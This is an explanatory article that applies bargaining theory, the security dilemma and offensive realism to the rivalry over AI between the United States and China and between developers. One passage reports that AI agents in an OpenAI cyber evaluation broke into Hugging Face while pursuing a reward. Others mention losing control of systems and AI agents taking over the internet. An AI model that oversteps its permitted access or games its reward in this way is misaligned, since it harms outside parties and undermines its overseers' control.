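# International-relations theories of war applied to the rivalry between AI developers and between states

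## How rational rivals can end up at war

International-relations theories of war explain why states fight, and why states that would prefer peace still arm, race and threaten each other. Scholars developed most of these theories in the twentieth century, with armies, territory and nuclear weapons in mind. Since about 2018, and much more since 2025, scholars and a growing number of policy analysts have applied them to competition over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), mainly between the United States and China, and more loosely between the companies that build it. They disagree about how well the theories fit, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing the basic theory, which is fairly simple.

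### Why a deal should exist

War kills soldiers, destroys cities and disrupts trade, whoever wins, and governments know this beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that some peaceful settlement should therefore suit both sides better than fighting, so to explain a war, one has to show what kept them from reaching it.

Many familiar explanations fail this test. For example, a government may expect to gain more from a war than it loses. That explains why it prefers war to getting nothing, but not why it prefers war to the deal its opponent should be willing to offer to avoid the fighting.

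A small example shows why a deal that both sides prefer to war should exist. Two states, A and B, dispute a province worth 1. If they fight, A takes the province with probability 0.6 and B takes it with probability 0.4, and each loses 0.1 from the fighting. On average, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A therefore prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both are better off than at war with any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7.

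Political scientists call this set of deals the bargaining range. In Fearon's notation it runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are each side's costs of war. Its width is the sum of the costs, here 0.2, which is the value the war would have destroyed. The costs are measured relative to the stakes, so two states with little to win from each other have high costs in this sense even if the fighting would do little damage.

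Unequal power does not eliminate the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. If A's chance of winning were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. A would get better terms, but the range would be just as wide. A large lead, in AI or anything else, therefore does not by itself give either state a reason to fight. The danger comes from leads that are hidden or about to change.

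Fearon's result requires three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two governments estimate it differently. Leaders must like half of the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing, though Fearon allows that Hitler may be an exception. The two sides must also be able to divide whatever they are quarrelling over.

### What can block it

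Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and it blocks a deal only when that side also has a reason to lie about it or guard it. Suppose that A has secretly improved its forces and puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, while B still puts its own chance at 0.6. A will now accept no less than 0.7 of the province and B will give up no more than 0.5, so no deal is acceptable to both. If A told B about its new forces, B would have little reason to believe it, because a state with no such forces would make the same claim to get better terms. Convincing proof might help B to prepare. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were about even if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese could not have corrected the Russians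 without explaining how they planned to fight, which would have spoiled the plan.

A commitment problem can arise even when neither side has secrets. Both sides would accept a particular deal, but at least one will later have reason to break it, and nothing can stop that side from doing so. Two firms in this position would sign a contract and rely on a court to enforce it. States live under anarchy, which in this field means the absence of any higher authority that can enforce agreements between them, rather than disorder.

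Fearon thinks that anarchy, a common explanation of war, explains little on its own, because it is always present and war is not. An explanation based on anarchy must also identify a situation in which a state would gain by breaking an agreement. He describes three. In the first, whoever strikes first gains a military advantage. In the second, one side is about to grow stronger. In the third, the states are bargaining over a source of power, so each concession leaves the state that makes it weaker when it faces the next demand. In 1939, for example, the Soviet Union wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Advanced computer chips pose a similar problem, because a government that trades them away in a settlement may face a stronger rival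 afterwards.

The remaining obstacle to a settlement is a stake that the parties cannot divide. If only one prince can sit on a throne, each possible settlement may leave at least one side preferring war. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that it explains much. States usually quarrel over several issues at once and can trade one for another. They can also pay for what they want, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They could even draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. When leaders rule out such arrangements, the reason is usually domestic politics rather than the nature of the stake.

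Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Suppose that the province from the earlier example cannot be divided. A and B could hold a lottery that gives A the whole province with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives it to B. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, and both do better than by fighting, because their odds are the same as in a war and they avoid the losses of war. But the loser may refuse to hand over the province. People often describe AI development as a race that only one side can win. On Powell's argument, even if the prize cannot be divided, there is still a deal that both sides prefer to war, but they may be unable to commit to accepting its outcome.

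That leaves two basic explanations, and Powell thinks formal theorists have relied too heavily on one of them, private information. If private information were the only cause of war, learning more about an opponent should make war less likely. But in the 1930s Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims.

Fearon's argument does not require leaders to be rational in fact. He accepts that some are deluded about their chances and that some start wars whose harm falls on other people, but he sets these cases aside to find out whether war could happen without them. Erik Gartzke's reply, *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out in a given case is close to a coin toss. The theory is therefore better for identifying dangerous situations than for predicting particular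 wars.

### Preemptive and preventive attack

Two of the commitment problems lead to different kinds of attack, which newspapers often confuse. A state attacks preemptively because it believes the other side is about to strike, and preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The political scientist Jack Levy separates the two by motive. Preemptors do not want a war but feel that they have no choice, while preventers want one in the short term because they expect to face worse conditions if they wait.

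Fearon explains preemption with the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have an open gunfight. The obvious bargain is to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings often help in business, but they do not help here because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is dead and cannot retaliate.

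The same thing can happen to A and B if attacking first improves a state's chances. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A will then keep the peace only for a share of at least 0.65, its expected gain from a surprise attack after costs. B wins with probability 0.55 if it attacks first, so it wants at least 0.45 and can leave A no more than 0.55. No division satisfies both. If A's chances are instead 0.65 and 0.55, the range of divisions both would accept shrinks to half its former width. In general, no such division exists once the gap between A's two chances is larger than the combined costs of the war.

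Fearon suspects that first-strike advantages rarely cause a war by themselves. European leaders had extreme ideas about the value of striking first in July 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides prefer to war, so that a secret or a quarrel that states would otherwise have managed leads to war.

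Preventive motives seem to him more common. In the first example, A wins with probability 0.6. Suppose both sides know that this will rise permanently to 0.9 next year. Today B can expect 0.3 from a war, after costs. Next year it could expect nothing, because 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, and A will be able to demand the entire province without fighting. To avoid an attack before then, A may sincerely promise never to ask for more than 0.6, but once it is stronger it will have good reason to ask for more. A can also hand over the whole province this year, but one year of holding it may not make up for B getting nothing in every later year. If the shift in power is large enough compared with the cost of fighting, B attacks now.

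B fears the peace it will later have to accept, and that can be reason enough to fight even if B doesn't expect A to invade. The calculation works even when neither side is aggressive and each understands the other's motives perfectly. German leaders before 1914 watched Russia's army grow and worried about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have promised restraint there, but Fearon remarks that nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was not worth proposing. This fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not think it caused the First World War on its own. Powell later worked out how large and how fast a shift in power has to be for bargaining to fail, and found the same mechanism behind preemptive attacks and disputes over strategic territory.

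An attack on a rival's data centres to keep it from finishing a powerful AI system would be preventive under these definitions. It would be preemptive only if the attackers believed that the rival was about to attack them.

### The terms of the AI debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher standard, requiring AI to match the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. According to Rendall and colleagues, the predicted dates have quickly moved earlier since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade, while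 a few maintain that it already exists.

The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. AI systems that do AI research could help build better systems, which would do the research better still, in a repeating cycle called an intelligence explosion. This may never happen, or physical limits and slow institutions may stretch it over many years. The speed matters for the theory of war because promises are hardest to trust when one country's power jumps suddenly.

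A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. In the example, it raises A's chance of winning to nearly 1 and lowers its costs to nearly 0. B then gets only what A chooses to give it, though A might be generous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study that adapts signalling models by Fearon and Powell to AI, starts from this case. The leading state knows whether it would respect its rival's sovereignty, but the rival does not, and may attack before the advantage arrives. Superintelligence might not bring a decisive strategic advantage, however. Some analysts worry that a superintelligent system could find an enemy's missile submarines or build a perfect missile defence, but Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts.

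Companies, more than governments, build these systems. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time.

As of mid-November 2026, the main rivalry between states is between the United States and China, which Rendall and colleagues place at the forefront of AI development. The American frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete with one another and with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump also said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according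 to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the countries would keep competing while they worked to reduce shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. In these announcements, the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" as its preferred name for AI in general, and the dialogue covers the testing of models well short of superintelligence in the scholarly sense.

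### What to ask about a rivalry

To apply the theory, an analyst first has to know what each side wants. Two governments that want security and prosperity could make many deals, while a government that wants lasting dominance has few to offer. The aims of the United States and China are less clear than talk of a race suggests. Rendall and colleagues doubt, at least on the public evidence, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

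Whether rivals can avoid war depends partly on how well each can judge the other's strength, how fast power is shifting, and whether anyone can enforce their promises. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and even its makers measure its abilities imprecisely. If power shifts slowly, the two sides can adjust their bargain as they go, but if it shifts within months, the weaker side may have only one chance to act. Two American companies can take each other to court, but the United States and China have no higher authority to enforce promises between them, and a channel for reporting incidents does not change that.

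## The view that AI rivalry is a security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to make itself safer make the other less safe, even though neither wants to attack. Each state may want only to be left alone, unlike the two in the earlier example, which wanted the same province. Yet both arm, and each takes the other's arms as a reason to buy more. On this view, Washington and Beijing push ahead with AI largely because each fears what the other would do with a lead. If that is right, they could both become safer by reassuring each other, and any safety either gained by racing would not last.

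### The original theory

The term "security dilemma" comes from John Herz's *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz described groups that live alongside each other with no authority above them. Each worries that another will attack or dominate it, so it acquires power to protect itself. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep accumulating power. Herz thought this had happened in most periods of history and that the nuclear standoff of his day was only an extreme case.

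The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at the same time. In a lecture, *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he said that people at war see only the enemy's sins. He added that historians writing long afterwards often find two sides that were each half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, in a predicament that set them against each other. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article about Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders and diplomats overcoming their mutual suspicion.

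In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma does not cause constant war because it is much worse in some circumstances than in others. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states have fewer harmless precautions available. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough for that could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built its own fleet before 1914, the British thought it could only be meant for use against them. They often overlooked that German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

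Jervis used a game to show how fear can keep two states from peace even when both prefer it. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side's best outcome is mutual restraint and its worst is holding back alone. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, an arms race at 2 and holding back alone at 1. It should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If holding back alone is a catastrophe, worth −5 instead of 1, the state has to be more than 87.5% sure of its rival, even though it gains no more from arming than before.

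Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. This fear was central to the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that letting the Soviets get the bomb first made catastrophe almost certain. Governments that think a rival's lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage are in the same position as the supporters.

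### How fear feeds on itself

Jervis traced the spiral to two linked failures of empathy. Leaders do not see that their own arms frighten others, so they do not see that others may be arming out of fear. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty proved Soviet guilt. Leaders who think this way also believe that the only drawback of more arms is the expense, and when in doubt they buy more.

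The spiral can occur even when states reason correctly, as Charles Glaser argued in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). He distinguishes states that seek only security from "greedy" states, which would expand even if they were already safe. When a state that seeks only security builds up its forces, its rival becomes easier to attack and may also have good reason to think worse of the state's motives.

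Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A is greedy. If A is greedy, it will certainly build up its forces. If A wants only security, there is a 50% chance it will build. When B sees A build, it should raise its estimate that A is greedy to one in three, and this reasoning is correct even if A is in fact harmless. But if every state in A's position would build, whatever its motives, B's estimate should stay at 20%. A buildup should therefore raise suspicion only to the extent that a peaceful state would have been less likely than a greedy one to build.

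### Jervis's two variables

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending at similar cost. Jervis split it into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. If the answer is 50 cents, the state must spend $50 million to offset a rival's extra $100 million. If the rival then needs only $25 million to restore its position, and so on, the arms race dies down, but it keeps growing if each reply has to be larger than the last increase. The second question, which matters most in a crisis, is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have.

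The second variable is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A fortress can protect territory but can't be used to invade. Russia built its railways with a wider gauge than its neighbours used, which made it harder for either side to invade the other. Most weapons are harder to classify. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, even though these seem purely defensive because they have to wait for enemy planes to arrive. Jervis accepted that the distinction is often unclear, but thought it enough that some weapons are plainly more useful for one purpose than the other.

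The two variables produce four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive forces from defensive ones** | The most dangerous situation. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | States still alarm one another, but all can be fairly safe if none demands too much. Jervis thought most of history looked like this. |
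| **Observers can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can arm without threatening others, and an aggressor's purchases give warning. An attack may still succeed. | The safest situation. Peaceful states have no need for offensive forces, and aggressors reveal themselves by acquiring them. |

Governments act on what they believe about the balance between offense and defense, and they are often wrong. Bismarck's short, decisive victories convinced Europe's leaders that attackers would win the next war quickly, so in 1914 each army hurried to move first. Instead, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. The British and French therefore expected the next war to be a stalemate too, but German tanks broke through in France in 1940.

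Nuclear weapons changed what counts as defence. Neither superpower could protect its cities, but each could have second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Jervis thought this made attack as pointless as a strong defence would. Missiles on submarines suited retaliation especially well because they were poor weapons for destroying other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without endangering the other's deterrent. But a system for shielding cities or hunting submarines was offensive in effect, because it would let its owner attack without fear of retaliation. If AI made either task easy, a country could undermine its rival's deterrent while sincerely trying to protect its own people.

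### The case for applying it to AI

*Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) gave an early version of the argument, based on uncertainty. Before the Second World War, the major powers knew roughly what tanks, aircraft and radar could do, but nobody was sure how an army would combine them until Germany did it. Militaries are building AI into tanks, submarines, supply systems and command centres, and nobody knows which of them will find the best way to use it. The future power of AI itself is even harder to predict. Meserole thought its progress was fairly predictable over a few years but not beyond that. Planners who cannot rule out a surprise have reason to prepare for one, and their preparations worry their rivals.

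Some of his technical guesses now look dated. He expected much from quantum computers and chips modelled on the brain, whereas Rendall and colleagues attribute AI's progress over the past decade to deep learning systems that improve with more data and computing power. This doesn't weaken his argument, which depends only on rivals being unsure. He also noticed that commercial markets are a source of information, which later talk of a race tends to ignore. When companies sell AI openly across borders, each government can see roughly what the other country has. Separating the two countries' AI industries would make them less dependent on each other, but each government would also know less about what the other country has.

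Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes how such a cycle began. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, made Chinese leaders anxious about falling behind in technology and strategy. They also saw ChatGPT as a threat to the country's ideology and to the regime. China responded by regulating generative AI while working to improve its own. DeepSeek's technical success then alarmed the United States, and the competition intensified.

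Each country reacted to the other's progress, as the theory predicts, and a consumer product was enough to set off these reactions. But two ambitious countries competing for profit or prestige might have behaved similarly. Part of China's fear was that chatbots would spread unwelcome ideas, a nonmilitary threat that military theories rarely consider. Jervis describes a similar fear after the Napoleonic Wars, when Austria's leaders worried that revolutions abroad would encourage revolt at home, and the Austrian statesman Metternich claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of the Italian states. Britain could be more relaxed because it was politically stable and protected by the sea. A government that feels insecure at home will find more foreign developments threatening, probably including AI that talks to its citizens.

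Rendall and colleagues give the most serious version of this view, because they start from the possibility that superintelligence would let a country dominate all others. They argue that this prospect, realistic or not, could set off an intense security dilemma. In 2024, a commission that advises the American Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. China may not be racing in this sense now, but Rendall and colleagues think it may feel compelled to start if enough Americans insist that a race is under way. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, likewise argues that calling the competition an arms race helps to bring one about.

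The theory is of most practical use if China has not yet decided whether to try to win an AI race, because American talk of a race could then create the rival that Americans fear. Such talk would do little harm if China were already determined to win. Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend that the United States share what it learns about making AI safe, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

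### Can anyone tell defensive AI from offensive AI?

In software, defensive work is very difficult to separate from offensive work. Someone has to find a flaw before repairing it, and finding it is also the first step in exploiting it. A model that is good at repairing flaws will therefore usually be good at exploiting them. Even a published repair can also help attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong and then attack computers whose owners have not installed it.

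Jervis's best test of whether a weapon is defensive is whether it is immobile, like a fort. This test doesn't help with AI models, because anyone who has a copy of one can direct it at a computer on another continent. His argument that weapons and strategies are almost always offensive if they need surprise to work is more useful. An undisclosed software flaw is valuable to an attacker only until the target's owner learns about it. A government that uses AI to find flaws and reports them to the software's makers is therefore behaving defensively, while one that keeps them secret is preparing to attack or at least keeping the option. But a rival can see which flaws a government reports, not which ones it keeps.

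Some uses of AI are easier to classify than others. Software that watches a country's own power grid for intruders threatens nobody, while a system built to track another country's submarines plainly threatens that country. A general-purpose model is harder to classify, because a company may train it to write code and a spy agency can use it to attack software. An observer who knows only that the model exists can infer little about what its owner wants. Nearly every country that can afford to build such models has good commercial reasons to do so, so building one should not by itself make a rival much more suspicious of the country's motives, though it may still make the rival less safe.

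### Which side gains?

In their 2021 chapter *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that the advantage can shift from attack to defence as both sides invest more. In a ground war between two small armies, neither can guard a long border, so attackers can slip through the gaps. As the armies grow, the defender can fill those gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in the search for software flaws.

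In a simplified example, better AI tools for finding software flaws make the defender's position worse at first and then much better. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently with equally good tools. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. If each side has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker finds about 10, and the defender has repaired about one of those, leaving 9 the attacker can use. If better AI raises the chance to 50%, the attacker finds about 50 and can use 25. At 90%, the attacker finds about 90, but the defender has repaired 81 of them, leaving 9. At 99%, only about one is left.

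The example overstates the strength of defenders in some respects. It assumes that they repair flaws at once, but hospitals and power stations may run old software for years. New programs also bring new flaws, and an attacker may need only one. However, the example also understates the defenders' strength in another respect, because two sides using similar models would tend to find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows about.

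The example also assumes that the two sides are equally capable. If the leader has a 90% chance of finding each flaw and the follower has 50%, the leader can use 45 flaws in the follower's copy of the program, while the follower can use only 5 in the leader's. AI could therefore favour defence when both countries have it and still leave the one that falls behind badly exposed. Jervis's argument that a strong defence with ordinary weapons can protect everyone similarly assumed states of roughly equal size. On this reasoning, a government might worry far more about its rival's lead than about AI in general.

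In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as an example of AI breaking rules in pursuit of a reward. The break-in is strong evidence that commercially developed models can attack real targets, but weak evidence about the balance between offense and defense, because nobody knows how many of the weaknesses the same models would have found and fixed if the defenders had used them first. Evaluations of attack alone cannot show where the world now is on the curve.

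The balance may be different outside software. Some analysts fear that AI will help attackers invent biological weapons, and a vaccine could take much longer to produce than the weapon. Some writers want to steer development towards AI that helps defenders, but Rendall and colleagues say more research is needed to learn whether this can work. Governments will probably have to act without knowing the answer, and Europe's experience before both world wars suggests that they will guess badly. Even a mistaken fear of a disarming first strike could make them quick to attack in a crisis.

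### Does civilian progress threaten anyone?

Although most AI is built for sale, a theory about weapons can still apply to it. In the nineteenth century, much of the worry about the balance between attack and defence concerned railways. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, compared British and Russian plans for lines near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum therefore leaned towards building, and did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

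Jervis adds that new transport lines alarmed other states more when they had no commercial value. By that standard, a data centre that serves paying customers should cause less alarm than one that serves only the army. But a government can also hide military use in a commercial data centre, since the same chips can run commercial and military work.

How much one country's civilian AI reduces another's safety depends on what the AI can do. A better system for answering customer complaints doesn't make other countries less safe, but a better coding model can, because a government with access to it may use it to attack foreign software. AI that makes a whole economy grow faster will eventually pay for more weapons, but so does any other source of growth, and states do not usually treat a neighbour's better harvests as a military threat. The theory applies most strongly where commercial progress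 leads quickly to military power. The Chicago thesis argues that the US and China compete mainly over the resources needed to build AI, namely chips, computing power and talent, and that races over such resources are the kind most closely associated with war. If so, the two governments may alarm each other long before either has built a weapon.

### If one side wants dominance

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, doubts that the differences between these situations matter much. He is a structural realist, who explains states' behaviour by anarchy and the distribution of power rather than by their particular aims. He finds that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, AI that favoured defenders would do little to ease the rivalry between the United States and China. In one exception, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths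 the size of America's in 1922, and in return the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, which left Japan's home waters safer. The bargain did not last, but for some years it reduced the threat each posed to the other. Competition is also much more common than war, so a theory that predicts competition nearly everywhere cannot identify which rivalries are likely to turn violent.

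A more damaging objection is that the dilemma exists only if both sides would stop once they felt safe. If one side wants dominance for its own sake, the other is right to be afraid, and reassurance makes that dominance easier to achieve. Jervis recognised this danger. British leaders in the 1930s believed that misplaced suspicion had helped to cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. The policy would have suited a frightened Germany, but it contributed to a war that devastated Europe. The Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance", and the aims of China's leaders are disputed, so nobody can assume that both governments want only security.

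A state may seek dominance out of fear. Historians have long argued over whether Germany went to war in 1914 to become a world power or to protect a weakening position. Jervis thought the question partly misleading, because German leaders believed that attacking was the best way to achieve both aims. Similarly, a government convinced that the first country to build superintelligence will control all the others will try to be first, whether it wants to rule or only to avoid being ruled. Its rivals cannot tell which motive it has by watching it race.

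Whether governments want security or dominance would matter if someone could reliably guarantee to both sides that neither would pull ahead. A government that wanted only security should accept the guarantee, while one that wanted to dominate would have reason to refuse. Many governments probably have both motives, and whether they accepted would depend on how much they wanted the lead for its own sake.

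## The view that one side must win the race

Many people in Washington believe that China's government wants to dominate its rivals. If they are right, China would treat an American pause in AI development as a chance to get ahead. The pause would help China catch up without making it any less hostile, and the United States would be safe only while it stayed in front. But people mean different things by winning the race. Some mean reaching superintelligence first and gaining a permanent lead, while others mean military strength or a large share of the world market.

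### When concessions make things worse

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two ways of misjudging a rival. A state may threaten a rival that wanted only security and frighten it, starting a spiral, or it may make concessions to a rival that wanted more all along and encourage it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of teaching notes on Jervis's book, calls the second case the deterrence model and traces it to two mistakes. First, a state gives something up hoping for better behaviour, but its rival concludes that threats work and demands more. Then, when the state finally sets a limit, the rival remembers the earlier retreat, dismisses the warning and goes too far. Firmness at the start might have prevented the resulting war.

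According to the notes, concessions are most dangerous when the rival is an aggressor and knows it. Such a rival assumes that its opponent knows this too, and so takes any concession as a sign of weakness. Conceding is also riskier when the rival is strong, its claim is illegitimate, or the thing conceded is a source of power, as in Fearon's example of the Finnish islands. China is strong and advanced chips are a source of power, but it is much less certain that China's leaders are aggressors. Another, more confusing type in the notes, modelled on the Kaiser's Germany, forgets each of its own aggressive acts as soon as it has committed them. Conciliation may be safer with such a state, even though it is an aggressor.

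*When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub, 2009) describes serious consequences of both mistakes. In 1950 Acheson publicly left South Korea outside the area that the United States would defend, and in 1990 the American ambassador failed to tell Saddam Hussein that Washington would fight for Kuwait. Both countries were then invaded. Khrushchev made the opposite mistake in 1962. He put missiles in Cuba to deter an American attack that he thought was coming, and this set off the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

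Racing can make sense even when it is far from certain that China wants dominance. Suppose that holding back would do the United States 10 units of harm if China wants dominance, and that racing would do it 2 units of harm if China wants only security. Racing then has the lower expected harm whenever the chance that China wants dominance is above one in six. But a race might also start a war, or lead developers to lose control of their systems. If those dangers raise the harm from racing to 10 units, the chance has to be above one in two. Even that threshold is too low, because a race could go wrong in the same ways if China did want dominance. People who agree on how likely China is to want dominance can therefore disagree about racing because they differ on how dangerous a race would be.

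### Offensive realism

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that a rival's present aims hardly matter. Defense.info's *Realism in an Age of Uncertainty* summarises the five assumptions of his theory, offensive realism: great powers live under anarchy, have some ability to attack each other, cannot be certain what the others will want in future, put survival first and act rationally. Mearsheimer concludes that the most reliable way to survive is to be more powerful than everyone else, so a great power will improve its position when it can. Even a state that wants only to survive ends up acting much like one that wants to dominate, since it never knows how much power will be enough.

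Mearsheimer thinks a great power can realistically hope to dominate only its own region, mainly because it is hard to send armies across oceans, but software crosses oceans easily. *Great Power Cyberpolitics and Global Cyberhegemony* tests the theory against American behaviour. It finds that the United States already uses offensive means to seek worldwide dominance in cyberspace, and proposes revising the theory to allow for this.

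Superintelligence could remove the regional limit. Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019) applied Mearsheimer's theory to AI. Rendall and colleagues, citing Tinnirello, suggest that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy, an order with one state above the rest. Tinnirello also discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. A government that accepted Mearsheimer's assumptions would not expect its rivals to follow that principle and would see little reason to follow it alone.

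However, the theory does not show that racing is wise. On Mearsheimer's assumptions, a lead is worth pursuing only if trying to get it makes the state safer. A state that puts survival first therefore has good reason to stay out of a race that is likely to provoke an attack or produce a system that nobody can control.

Offensive realism also makes evidence about China's aims less useful, because even proof that Beijing wants only prosperity today would not show what a later Chinese government will want. But Americans who want to win the race usually argue that the Chinese Communist Party is seeking dominance now, a claim that can be checked.

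### What Americans want to win

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for racing in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that superintelligence would be decisive, that the Chinese Communist Party would realise this, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that he called for a trillion-dollar programme to build computing and energy infrastructure and so beat China.

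Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead would make AI safer. A country a year ahead can spend six months making its systems safe and still finish first, which a lead of a few weeks would not allow. He argued that the longer lead would also let Washington negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues doubt several steps in this plan. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. China would then have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly might also help a dictator at home. The lead would improve safety only if the government and the developers were willing to use it for safety work, and they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment, the problem of making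 AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the same idea an official recommendation when it called for a Manhattan-style programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project gave the United States a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test. Those who expect a permanent winner this time have to explain why the follower would not catch up again. They usually answer that the leader's AI would keep improving itself faster than the follower's could.

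The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has the tagline "Winning the Race", and its first line describes a race for "global dominance". But the administration wants to win market share: David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said winning meant a world that runs on American technology rather than Chinese. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Transformer reports that the plan relies on wide adoption of American technology, along with fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more government purchases, especially by the Department of Defense. A large market share may bring influence and money, but nobody needs to win it permanently, and other countries can still buy from both sides.

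President Trump's statements come closer to describing a contest with one winner. In September 2026 he said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The next day he called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026).

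He was responding to calls for a slowdown, including one from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who also wants America to stay ahead. Amodei had just published an essay asking developers to slow their work on frontier AI. He predicted that without a slowdown, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, and that Washington should keep its restrictions on selling China the most advanced chips and the machines that make them.

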